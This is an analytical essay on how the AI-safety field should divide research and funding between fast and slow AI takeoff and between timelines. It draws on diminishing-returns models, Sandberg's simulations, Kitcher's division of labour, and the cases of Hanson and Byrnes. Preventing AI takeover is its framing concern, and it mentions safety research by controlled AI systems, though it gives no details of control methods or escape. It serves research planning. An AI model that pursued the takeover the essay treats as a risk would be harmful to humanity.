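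Forethought expects later automation to go with slower takeoff. AI can improve software faster than it can improve chip designs or build more chip factories, and it will probably learn to do the software work first. Also, if advances in AI are hard to make, AI research will take longer to automate and progress afterwards will be slower. But the link is loose enough that someone could expect automation in 2027 followed by years of delay while laboratories wait for computing power, or automation in 2045 followed by a takeoff that lasts a month.

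The note also covers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which the break-even calculation leaves out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power or a war ruins civilisation. Two of the people behind the note estimated the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them together to value the future on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. One gave it 0.21 on short timelines, 0.27 on medium ones and 0.14 on long ones. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both thought the future would be worth most on medium timelines, about 30–50% more than on short ones and 55–90% more than on long ones. They think a faster takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely on short timelines, and that authoritarian governments gain influence on long ones.

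Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on medium timelines would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on short timelines to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this, and advises them to focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035. On short timelines, funders would struggle to find projects that could use tens of billions of dollars, while a longer, slower transition might let them fund safety research by large numbers of controlled AI systems. Forethought advises people whose work would improve the future only if there is no takeover to tentatively plan for 2045, because it thinks a takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

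The advice also doesn't account for how likely each date is, and Forethought says that a large difference in probability could outweigh the differences in leverage. The two estimators called several of their numbers "illegible guesses" and said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made short timelines look best. The advice to treat researchers and funders separately is more reliable than the percentages, because it is based on the fact that money, unlike working time, can be saved for later.

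A group can't use the 30–50% figure as an estimate of how much better slow takeoff is than fast takeoff. Even if a difference of that size applied to takeoff speed, it would raise the break-even probability in the original example only from 1% to about 1.5%. The guesses about how much work others will do, and how much any of it would affect the outcome of a fast takeoff, would still matter much more.

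## Dividing a field's effort among scenarios

A break-even probability shows which scenario should get the next unit of work, but not when to stop adding work there. Because returns diminish, someone directing the whole field would move effort between scenarios until the last unit did equal good in each.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a field has a fixed budget to divide among several scenarios. Each scenario has a probability *p* and a value at stake *v*, and receives an amount of effort *a*. If the scenario happens, the effort brings a benefit of *v* × *u*(*a*), where *u* rises more and more slowly as effort grows. The best split makes the sum of

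*p* × *v* × *u*(*a*)

over all the scenarios as large as possible.

The answer depends on how quickly *u* flattens. If the value of the next unit of effort is proportional to *a*^(−η), then η (eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. When η is 1, doubling the effort on a scenario halves the value of the next unit there, and benefits grow with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumed. When η is ½, doubling lowers that value by 29%, and benefits grow with the square root of effort. When η is 2, doubling lowers it by 75%, and benefits approach a ceiling.

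Whenever the next unit would do more good in one scenario than in another, the field can gain by moving effort. At the best split no such gains remain, so *p* × *v* × *a*^(−η) is the same for every scenario. Solving for *a* gives

*a* ∝ (*p* × *v*)^(1/η)

With a 5% chance of fast takeoff, a 95% chance of slow takeoff and the same value at stake in both, *p* × *v* is 19 times as large for slow takeoff. Under square-root returns 1/η is 2, so slow takeoff should get 19², or 361, times as much effort. The other cases work in the same way:

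| η | Benefits | Effort on slow takeoff per unit on fast | Fast takeoff's share | Its share if *v* is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Grow with the square root | 361 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 1 | Grow with the logarithm | 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | Approach a ceiling | 4.4 | 19% | 28% |

Hanson told AI Impacts that people should list scenarios, "devote effort in proportion to the probability of scenarios", and then adjust for extreme consequences. If the scenarios' values are equal, his starting rule is exactly right only under logarithmic returns. If fast takeoff has a 5% probability, the rule would give it about 18 times too much effort under square-root returns and about a quarter of the right amount if η is 2.

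The value *v* should count only what work can change. If three times as much is at stake in a fast takeoff, its share under logarithmic returns rises from 5% to 14%. If effort also changes the outcome only a tenth as much, the share drops to about 1.6%. Other differences matter less. Cotton-Barratt notes that an extra unit of work is less likely to solve a problem if its possible difficulty spans a wider range, but widening the range from three orders of magnitude to six only halves the chance. Halving *v* for fast takeoff would lower its share from 5% to 2.6%.

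Logarithmic returns are also convenient because the split doesn't depend on how finely the planner divides up the future. Suppose the planner replaces slow takeoff with two kinds of slow takeoff, each with a 47.5% chance and each needing its own research. Fast takeoff's share stays at 5% under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns it doubles to about 0.6%, and with η at 2 it falls from 19% to 14%. So a planner who rejects logarithmic returns also has to decide which scenarios need separate work, and two people with the same beliefs could reach different splits because they drew up different lists of scenarios.

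The steepness of returns matters most for very unlikely scenarios. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of when AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental tasks. The forecast gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later dates. If each period needs separate work and has equal value at stake, those percentages are also the right shares of effort under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns the shares would be 28%, 44%, 6% and 21%, and with η at 2 they would be 27%, 30%, 18% and 25%. The current term gets about the same share each time, and no period gets everything. Ord also argues against acting as if the most likely term were certain, because that would give up the chance to hedge against early AI or to use the extra time if AI comes late.

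### How steeply returns diminish

Most of the available evidence concerns research in general. Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns supports an η of 1, but he treats his "law" as a good first-order approximation, like Moore's law. He also credits earlier writers, including the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, with arguing for logarithmic returns in some contexts. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviews evidence from fields such as computer chips, agriculture and health, and finds considerable agreement that constant research effort does not bring constant progress, at least by one measure of progress. This is good evidence that returns diminish but weaker evidence about η, because it follows whole fields over decades, while a planner wants to know what would happen if twice as many people had worked on one scenario from the start.

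There is also an argument for a higher η. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a researcher who can tell roughly which lines of inquiry are promising and pursues the best ones first. If their promise ranges over many orders of magnitude, the researcher makes only bounded progress towards the best possible result. Returns are then worse than logarithmic, although the two look similar over a wide range of effort. A scenario in which a few good ideas produce most of the progress would fit this description, and an unlikely scenario should then get a share of the effort larger than its probability.

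A planner who can't settle the value of η can still work out how much effort a wrong value would waste. The next table shows this waste for the 5% example with equal values, measured as the share of the budget that the field could give up and still do as well if it divided the rest optimally.

| Share given to fast takeoff | Cost if η = ½ | Cost if η = 1 | Cost if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0% | 9% | 92% |
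| 5% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| 19% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 39% | 28% |

Giving fast takeoff 10% of the effort, twice its probability, loses no more than 8% in any of the three cases. Giving it half loses a lot in all of them. Ignoring it almost completely loses little, or is even the right choice, if returns diminish slowly, but it loses a great deal if they diminish quickly, because the first few units of effort on a neglected scenario are then extremely valuable. Uncertainty about η is therefore a reason to give an unlikely scenario a somewhat larger share than its probability, but not to give it half.

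The formula can also mislead when a scenario's share is very small, because it assumes that the first hour of work is the most valuable. A lone researcher may achieve little without colleagues, data or a reputation. AI Impacts describes a framework in which an organisation becomes more efficient as it grows, up to some threshold, and less efficient beyond it. In a field of 300 people, a 0.3% share is about one person. If useful work on fast takeoff takes a team of at least five, the field should choose between funding five people and funding nobody, rather than fund one person because of the formula.

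### Sandberg's simulations

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, tested a similar model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. Hanson had just defended his work on brain emulation against the objection that other kinds of AI were more likely, claiming that, because of diminishing returns, attention should be "spread out more evenly than are probabilities". Sandberg shared this intuition and wanted to know when it holds.

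In Sandberg's model, exactly one of *N* scenarios will happen. A planner divides one unit of effort among them and receives a payoff equal to the square root of the effort given to the scenario that happens. Every scenario is therefore equally valuable, and η is ½. The planner gives each scenario effort in proportion to its probability raised to a power α (alpha). If α is 0, every scenario gets the same effort. If α is 1, each scenario's share of effort equals its probability, and if α is larger, the likelier scenarios get a share larger than their probability. Sandberg drew the probabilities at random many times and recorded how well each value of α did.

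He began with a planner who knows the true probabilities. With two scenarios, an even split gave an average utility of about 0.71, and favouring the more likely scenario raised this to about 0.8. The best α was around 2, the value the allocation formula gives for square-root returns. Favouring the more likely scenario also beat the even split in about three-quarters of the trials, though the results varied more because the planner sometimes favoured the wrong scenario. Raising α further slowly lowered the average. Putting everything on the more likely scenario works out to an average of 0.75, still better than the even split. With 100 scenarios the pattern was similar, but all the averages were lower because the planner was less likely to have put much effort into the right one.

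This result went against both Sandberg's intuition and Hanson's. The best argument he had for an even spread was that it leaves little to regret, since somebody has worked on whatever happens. With 100 scenarios, the even spread beat the more focused split in a sizable fraction of trials, but its average result was lower. A field that wants to do the most good should care about the average. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists choosing the plan with the least regret over the plan with the most impact as a common mistake.

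Sandberg thought the trouble was that real planners don't know the probabilities, so he gave the planner estimates that were pure noise, drawn from the same distribution as the true probabilities but unrelated to them. An even split was now best on average as well as safest. But acting on the noise did surprisingly little harm. With two scenarios, dividing effort in proportion to the random estimates gives an average of 0.67, against 0.71 for an even split. With 100 scenarios, a planner who concentrates on a few of them usually chooses the wrong ones but occasionally does very well because one of them happens. Sandberg compares this to forecasters who study one future in great detail and are highly praised on the rare occasion when it happens.

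Between these extremes, he mixed the true probabilities with noise. The more weight the true probabilities had, the more the planner should favour the scenarios that looked likely, and at equal weights the best α was already about 2. So a planner needs only moderately good estimates to benefit from acting on them. This weakens the case for spreading effort evenly over fast and slow takeoff, because the evidence about takeoff speed is poor but not pure noise.

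Hanson's claim needs either poor information about the probabilities or returns that diminish faster than logarithmically. Diminishing returns alone don't establish it, because Sandberg assumed square-root returns, which also diminish, and found that the best α is 2 when the probabilities are known. With logarithmic returns the best α would be 1. With η at 2 it would be ½, so even a planner who knew the probabilities perfectly should spread effort more evenly than the probabilities. Sandberg noted that logarithmic returns would have made the differences between strategies smaller, and that milder diminishing returns would have made them larger.

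### Paying to learn the probabilities

In the last version of the model, the planner spends part of the budget on estimating the probabilities and the rest on the scenarios. The planner divides the estimation effort equally among 100 scenarios, and the error in each estimate falls with the square root of the effort spent on it. Sandberg varied how hard the probabilities were to learn.

He found research into the scenarios' probabilities surprisingly inefficient. It takes effort away from the scenarios themselves, and the most it can gain is the modest difference between an even split and the best one. If the probabilities are very hard to learn, the planner should skip the research and divide the effort evenly. If they are easy to learn, a little research is enough. Research deserves a substantial share of the effort only when the probabilities can be learned but learning them takes a lot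 of work. In the two-scenario case, going from no knowledge of the probabilities to perfect knowledge raises the average from 0.71 to 0.81, which justifies putting at most 24% of the total effort into research.

A field that already has some idea of the probabilities should be willing to spend much less on refining them. If it finds 1%, 5% and 15% equally believable for fast takeoff, as in the earlier example, then with logarithmic returns and equal values it should give fast takeoff 7% of its budget, the average of the three. Finding out which figure was right would be worth just under 3% of the budget. That would fund a lot of forecasting, but it is small compared with the attention that the dispute over takeoff speed has received. Cotton-Barratt suggests studying the other quantities in his comparison of early and late AI too. He thought it might be easy to improve the estimates because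 few people had examined most of them.

Sandberg eventually sided with Hanson. He thought people should stop clustering around favourite scenarios and explore as many as feasible, because the number of possible futures is very large and extra forecasting soon stops helping. This is sensible advice for people surveying the whole future, since many scenarios have nobody working on them and no good probability estimate. It is less helpful for choosing between two takeoff speeds that researchers have argued about for years.

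### Adding the work that others will do later

So far the budget has covered all the work that anyone will ever do. In practice a field decides only how to spend what it has now, and more work may follow. Suppose it has 10 units to spend today and expects others to do 990 units later, but only if takeoff is slow. If it spends *a* units on fast takeoff, a fast takeoff will have had *a* units of relevant work and a slow one 1,000 − *a*. With logarithmic returns and equal values, the field should maximise

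*p* × ln(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1,000 − *a*)

The best *a* is 1,000 × *p*, or all 10 units if that comes to more than 10. At a 5% chance of fast takeoff, the ideal amount would be 50 units. The field has only 10, so all of them should go to fast takeoff. At 0.5% the ideal is 5 units, and the field should divide its present work equally. The amount of later work makes a large difference:

| Later work if takeoff is slow | Units for fast takeoff now, at 5% | Units for fast takeoff now, at 0.5% |
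|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 90 units | 5 | 0.5 |
| 190 units | 10 | 1 |
| 990 units | 10 | 5 |

A visitor to this field today would find every researcher working on a scenario they all considered 5% likely, and might well accuse them of having the wrong default. Both the visitor and the researchers would divide effort in proportion to probability, but the visitor counts only the work under way, while the researchers count all the work that people will do. Moving all 10 units away from slow takeoff reduces its eventual total by 1%. It also gives fast takeoff 20 times as much preparation as the half unit it would get if only current work were divided.

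The tilt toward fast takeoff doesn't require logarithmic returns, but its size depends on the form of the returns. Under square-root returns, a 5% chance of fast takeoff justifies giving it about 2.8 of the 10 present units, roughly 100 times what it would get if there were no later work. If η is 2, all 10 units should go to fast takeoff.

### When later work doesn't come or comes too late

This calculation depends on the 990 units. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10–25% a year. If the 10 units are this year's work and the field grows at that rate, it will need 14 to 24 years to do another 990. If a slow takeoff lasted five years, the field would do only about 70–100 more units in that time, and at a 5% chance of fast takeoff it should spend about 4–6 of its present 10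 units on the fast scenario. A group that puts everything into fast takeoff is therefore counting on a much longer wait or on a surge of effort from outside, perhaps from governments, companies or AI systems that can do the research.

The field should also allow for the chance that the later work never comes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of the 990 units and a 20% chance of none. The value of the next unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total, so, as Cotton-Barratt points out, a planner should average that fraction rather than the total. For a slow takeoff, the fraction averages about 0.021, as if the total were only 48 units, while the average total is about 800. At a 5% chance of fast takeoff, the best split then gives that scenario about 2 of the 10 present units instead of all 10. Logarithmic returns exaggerate this effect, because they treat a scenario with no work as infinitely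 bad, but a small risk that later work won't come still matters much more than its effect on the average total suggests.

The amount of later work might also depend on what the field does now. If each unit of work on slow takeoff now leads to 99 units later, and there is no other later work, the field should devote half a unit to fast takeoff and 9.5 to slow takeoff, just as it would if no later work existed. Strongly favoring fast takeoff is right only if others will work on slow takeoff regardless of what the field does now.

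Even plentiful later work may not make up for lost time. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares some research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. If a later unit achieves a tenth as much as a present one, 990 later units count as 99, and a 5% chance of fast takeoff justifies spending about 5.5 of the 10 present units on that case. If a later unit achieves a hundredth as much, the fast case should get 1. But later researchers will know more about the systems they face. If this makes each later unit worth two present ones, even a 0.5% chance of fast takeoff justifies spending almost all 10 units on it.

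These adjustments differ by type of work, so a field shouldn't apply one figure to everything it does. Checking how a particular AI system reasons may be easy to postpone until the system exists. Forethought gives examples of work for longer timelines that can lose value if delayed, such as helping candidates for junior political office who may later hold higher office, or building up AI safety research in China. If similar work would matter in a slow takeoff, it deserves part of the present budget even when most research on slow takeoff can wait.

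Ord's 2026 essay applies much the same reasoning to the date of powerful AI. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for its early arrival, and that humanity as a whole should lean towards preparing for it somewhat more than the probabilities alone would suggest. But he thinks specialists are already hedging strongly against early AI. He sees a risk that they are going further and betting on it, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. In July, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview, he agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

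Ord also shows that some slow projects lose little value to the risk of being too late. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect and that there is a one-in-five chance AI transforms the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A neglected project that produces results sooner can still be the better choice. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time, even after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

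## Deciding whether a small group should work on an unlikely scenario

Suppose the best split for a field gives fast takeoff 5% of the effort. A group of 20 people that copied this split would assign one person to fast takeoff and 19 to slow takeoff. That would make sense only if the other groups already divided their effort about right. A small group can usually do more good by putting all its people where the field has too few.

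### The rule for a small group

With logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit of effort on a scenario is proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the effort it already gets. If fast takeoff has probability *p* and a share *s* of the field's effort, and the stakes are equal, the next unit does

(*p* / *s*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*))

times as much good on fast takeoff as on slow takeoff. With a 5% probability and 2% of the effort, this comes to about 2.6. With 40% of the effort it comes to about 0.08, so the group would do nearly 13 times as much good by working on slow takeoff. If there are more than two scenarios, the group should choose the one whose probability is highest relative to its share of effort.

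Hanson's remark about small relative budgets follows from this rule. If nobody else studies a scenario with a 2% chance, an institute with 2% of the field's money can spend its whole budget on it, while an institute with 10% should spend only a fifth. If other groups already spend 1% of the field's money on the scenario, the institute with 2% should spend half its budget on it. So a group also has to find out how much others are already spending on the scenario.

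The result depends on how steeply returns diminish. This table shows how much good the next unit does on fast takeoff for every 1 it would do on slow takeoff, if fast takeoff has a 5% chance:

| Fast takeoff's share of effort | Square-root returns (η = ½) | Logarithmic returns (η = 1) | Steeper returns (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 5.2 | 516 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 2.6 | 126 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1 | 19 |
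| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

A 40% share is too much in every column, so a group can be fairly confident that it should avoid a scenario with that share. It can't be as confident about a scenario with a 2% share, which could be far too little or already too much.

The shares should include work that others will do later. In the earlier example, there are 10 units of work now and 990 later if takeoff is slow. Suppose 4 of the present units go to fast takeoff. That is 40% of today's effort, but the next unit of work on fast takeoff is still worth about 13 times as much as one on slow takeoff. Counting only today's work would give 0.08 times.

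### Kitcher's model of divided labour

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher described a similar problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so everyone uses it, and if it fails, no one has tried the other method. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but together they would have had a better chance if some had used the less promising method.

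In Kitcher's first version, a method with *n* workers has a chance *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) of succeeding. Here *p* is its chance with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers bring it close to that limit. He assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* workers in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)) / 2*k*

as long as this is less than *N*. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and the methods' chances are 76% and 4%, the same 19-to-1 odds as in the fast-takeoff example:

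| *k* | Best split | Chance of success | Chance if everyone uses the likelier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 and 49 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 79 and 21 | 77% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 100 and 0 | 66% | 66% |

When *k* is 1, a handful of people can achieve nearly everything a method is capable of, so the community loses almost nothing by moving the others off the likelier method. When *k* is 0.02, even 100 people can't exhaust the likelier method, so nobody should leave it. Dividing the labour therefore helps most when the community is large and extra people soon add little to any one method. The gains in this example are modest because the second method can add at most four percentage points.

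Kitcher then asked whether selfish scientists would divide themselves better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A method then becomes less attractive as more people use it. With *k* at 1, the chemists settle with 95 on one method and 5 on the other, the same split that proportional effort would give, and their chance of success is within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible. With *k* at 0.05, however, they all stay on the same method despite the prize, because a chemist who switched would have a 0.2% chance of winning, against nearly 0.8% for staying.

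A method may also need a critical mass of workers. In Kitcher's second version, the first few workers achieve little for their number, progress then speeds up, and finally the method has all the people it can use. Suppose each method needs four people to reach its full chance of success, and all 100 chemists are on the likelier one. A chemist who switched alone would have about a 0.6% chance of the prize, less than the 0.76% for staying. Two who switched together would have a 1% chance each. Kitcher concluded that laboratory heads who take their staff with them can make a community more flexible. A small research group has the same advantage over an individual who is considering leaving a crowded subject.

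One of Kitcher's real examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, yet the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time was against them. He also considered whether scientists could all believe the likelier theory while some pursued the other. He thought this made sense only for people who see themselves as contributing to a community's project. The same condition applies to a group that gives fast takeoff a 5% chance and plans for it anyway.

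### Criticisms of the model

The main objection is that scientists know too little for the model to work. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out that the scientists in Kitcher's model, and in a later one by Michael Strevens, know what everyone else is working on and how each project's chance of success depends on the number of workers. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project, each trying to add as much as possible to a project's chance of success. With full information, they divided themselves much as Strevens's model predicts.

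Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the scientists at random points on a surface and let each see only colleagues within a certain distance. When each scientist could see roughly 37% of the surface or less, most of them chose the easier project, although the best split would have put most of them on the harder one. When each could see less than about an eighth of the surface, nobody chose the harder project. A scientist who sees few colleagues thinks few people are working on either project, and so overestimates how much one more person would add to the popular one.

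Disagreement about how easy the projects were had a smaller effect, putting between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, usually the easier one. With 50 scientists, about 17% were on the wrong project even when they disagreed very little, but this time it was the harder one. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined poor visibility with disagreement, the two errors sometimes partly cancelled out.

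These results suggest that a small group should spend more time finding out what others do than refining its probabilities. The group has an advantage over the simulated scientists because, under logarithmic returns, it only needs to know each scenario's share of effort, which it can estimate from a sample without knowing the size of the field. But the sample has to be representative, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that it would be, because researchers mostly talk to people with similar interests. A group that met most of its contacts at a workshop on fast takeoff, for example, could overestimate the share of researchers who study it.

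They also question what a 25% chance of success could mean for a project nobody will repeat. Phlogiston chemistry, which explained burning by a substance that doesn't exist, could never have revealed the real principles of chemical reactions, so its objective chance was zero. On their view, the probabilities in these models are bets, and scientists have no reason to agree on them. This objection matters less for a group choosing between takeoff scenarios, because it can act on its own estimate as long as it recognises that others have theirs.

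Kitcher called his account very schematic and listed several things it leaves out, including differences in talent. He also said it would be highly surprising if science's existing institutions were the best ones. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labor depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand. Institutions probably matter more for work on the future than for chemistry. A chemist who uses an unpopular method can win the prize within a few years, while someone who prepares for an unlikely takeoff will probably never see it happen. Their rewards come from colleagues, who may prefer work on the scenario they already discuss.

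### Hanson and brain emulation

Hanson complained of this himself in *Idea Talkers Clump*, which describes people who were indignant with him for studying the wrong scenario. His book *The Age of Em* assumes that the first AI with broad human-level ability will be brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. His critics expected more familiar kinds of AI software to come first. Hanson estimated that their scenario got at least 100 times as much attention as his, and he very much doubted that it was 100 times as likely. He offered a bet in which he would receive $1,000 if ems came first and pay $100 if other AI did.

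That bet breaks even if ems have a 1 in 11 chance. If they have that chance and get a hundredth of the attention that other AI gets, the next unit of effort would do ten times as much good on ems as on other AI under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns, it would do the same amount of good on either. So if Hanson's odds were about right, his choice looks excellent or merely acceptable, depending on η.

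He originally went further, claiming that even if ems were only 1% as likely as other AI, much more than 1% of thinkers should study them. He withdrew this after Cotton-Barratt reminded him that with logarithmic returns, the best amount of effort to put into a scenario is proportional to its probability. If ems were 1% as likely, they already had about the right amount of attention. Even so, his critics would have had little reason to be indignant, because when effort is divided in the best way, one more researcher does equal good on either scenario.

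Hanson saw little sign that the subject needed a critical mass, and he noticed sharply diminishing returns to further work while writing the book. His evidence for the 100-to-1 ratio was his own impression. The bet is somewhat better evidence of what he believed, since he could lose money on it, though $100 is a small stake on something that might take decades to settle. Language models have since made ordinary AI look much more likely to come first. Someone choosing the same subject today would need to show that attention to ems has fallen along with the chance that they arrive first.

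A book about one scenario can also help people in others. Sandberg quotes Hanson's estimates in his review of *The Age of Em*. Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures. If those assumptions have a 1 in 11 chance, the futures where they hold account for only about 3 of those 10 percentage points, so most of the book's value would have to come from futures where they fail.

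Some of the economics of ems (brain emulations) carries over to other kinds of AI. Sandberg thought that any worker people can copy like software, whether an em or another kind of AI, would probably make the economy grow radically. He also thought neuroscience and economics make a world of ems somewhat more predictable than a world of AI designed from scratch. A small group may reasonably prefer a scenario it can say something definite about, but it should be able to name the conclusions that would still hold if the scenario turned out to be wrong.

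### A grant to study gradual AI

Open Philanthropy had to make a similar decision in 2016. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes a three-year grant of $277,435 to Hanson to work out the social consequences of human-level AI. He was to assume that it would come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single firm or state in control. The total includes $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in 2017 to cover the cost of releasing him from teaching, and was less than half of what MIRI had raised in its 2015 summer fundraiser.

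Open Philanthropy didn't think the scenario Hanson planned to analyse was necessarily the most likely way for AI to develop. It expected the work to produce useful data and to show other people how to analyse other scenarios. It thought Hanson unusually well suited to the project because of his knowledge of economics and AI, his originality and the quality of *The Age of Em*, though it did not agree with everything in the book. He already had an outline and a plan, so the work could start at once. Open Philanthropy's main worry was that the scenario might prove very unlikely for foreseeable reasons, such as advanced AI being very different from other software. It accepted that risk because it wanted people to analyse many scenarios.

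The funder also asked what would happen without its money. It was fairly confident that nobody else planned to fund the project, and it did not believe Hanson would do the work soon without pay. His proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, made the same case to another funder, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. He had written *The Age of Em* without a grant and had plenty of other projects to work on, and he knew of nobody else who was inclined to do this work. He planned to start with a broad qualitative survey because, in his experience, that finds the easy insights faster than formal models do.

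An applicant has an interest in saying that nobody else will do the work, so a funder should check. If there had been a one-in-four chance that Hanson would do the same analysis anyway, the grant's expected value would have been a quarter lower. The claim was plausible in this case, since Hanson wrote in *AI As Software Grant* that he had never had support for his work on the future before.

The grant fits the small-group rule, although Open Philanthropy published no probability or share of effort. It also shows that a scenario can be neglected without being unlikely. Hanson thought gradual AI with many competing systems was the more likely future, but he couldn't name anyone else who was studying its consequences in this way. He also hoped the work would be useful to people who disagreed with him. He invited anyone who expected future software to be different to explain how, in terms economists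 or software engineers would recognise, so that he could try to adjust his analysis.

### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, has chosen to work on a scenario close to the one Hanson doubts. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never lead to superintelligence, and that somebody will instead discover a learning method similar to the brain's. He expects that people could use it to train a human-level system on about one consumer graphics card. Once the method was clearly relevant to human-level AI, a small team might need only 0–30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. He estimates that this would take between zero and two years, so only the quicker versions are fast takeoffs by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition.

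Byrnes estimates, from his own impression rather than a survey, that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He names several organisations where he believes nearly everyone thinks this way, and reports having to scroll through 20 posts on a specialist forum to find one that did not depend on language models. He has worked on the alternative, brain-like AI, since at least 2022, when he published a series on its safety.

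He works on this scenario because he thinks it is likely, not as a hedge. But a funder who gives it only a small chance could still support his work. If sudden brain-like AI had a 5% chance and received 1% of the field's effort, and returns to effort were logarithmic, the next unit of effort there would do about five times as much good as elsewhere. A field can benefit from a researcher's confidence in an unpopular idea even when other researchers don't share that confidence, as geology did with du Toit and continental drift.

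The funder has to define the scenario the same way when estimating its probability and its share of effort. A fast takeoff could also begin with language models that automate AI research, and many people work on that. Suppose fast takeoff of any kind has a 5% chance, and sudden brain-like AI accounts for a tenth of that, or 0.5%. If this narrower scenario gets 1% of the effort, the next unit of effort there does only half as much good as elsewhere. Someone who compared the 5% chance of any fast takeoff with the 1% of effort on the brain-like kind would wrongly conclude that the brain-like kind was badly neglected.

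Byrnes also argues that people must do this work early. He expects the new systems to remain obscure until shortly before they become superintelligent, so researchers would have little time to test them or use them to help with alignment. Researchers can start now, however, by studying the brain. A commenter on his post disagreed and expected weaker versions of the new method to appear first, running on very large computers and perhaps combined with language models. The commenter thought such systems could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In that case, many other people would notice the new method and start working on it, and Byrnes's early work would make less difference. Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about language models and doesn't want to discourage others from preparing for them.

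### When the rule misleads

If useful work on a scenario takes at least five people, a group of three shouldn't start alone, even if the formula gives a ratio of 50. But it could do very well by joining two people who have already begun. Sandberg noted that if each scenario requires a minimum effort, a planner has to cover fewer scenarios. A small group should therefore compare complete plans, such as "three of us join this team for two years".

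Too many groups may also switch to the unlikely scenario at once. Suppose fast takeoff has a 5% chance of happening and gets 2% of the field's effort, and ten groups, each with 1% of the field, are working on slow takeoff. Each group calculates that it would do 2.6 times as much good on fast takeoff. If all ten move, fast takeoff's share rises to 12%, and the next unit of effort there does only about 0.4 times as much good as one on slow takeoff. Only three should have moved. The groups can avoid this by announcing their plans before they hire anyone, or by asking a funder who knows all ten to choose which should move. If they can't communicate at all, each could move with a probability of 30%, so that on average three would.

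The groups that move will also tend to be the ones that think fast takeoff is most likely. Suppose fast takeoff already gets 5% of the field's effort, and half of the groups give it a 10% chance while the rest give it 2.5%. Each group with the 10% estimate will conclude that work on fast takeoff is about twice as valuable as work on slow takeoff, and they may all switch. The field would then devote half its effort to a scenario that its groups, on average, consider about 6% likely. Before it moves, a group should ask whether others have considered the same work and decided against it, and why.

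Estimates can also be too rough to rank the scenarios. If the probability of fast takeoff could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, and its share of effort anywhere from 1% to 4%, the ratio could be as low as 0.24 or as high as 17. A central estimate of 2.6 is a weak reason to switch to fast takeoff. A group whose experience makes it three times as productive on slow takeoff should keep working on that, because the factor of three outweighs the 2.6. A very crowded scenario is easier to judge. If fast takeoff already received 40% of the effort, it would need a 40% probability to break even.

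### How small a chance is too small

Even a well-chosen project will probably make no difference. If a fast takeoff has a 5% chance of happening, and a group's work would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether it ends well, the group has 5 chances in a million of changing the outcome. In the earlier example of 800 billion future lives, that is still worth four million lives on average.

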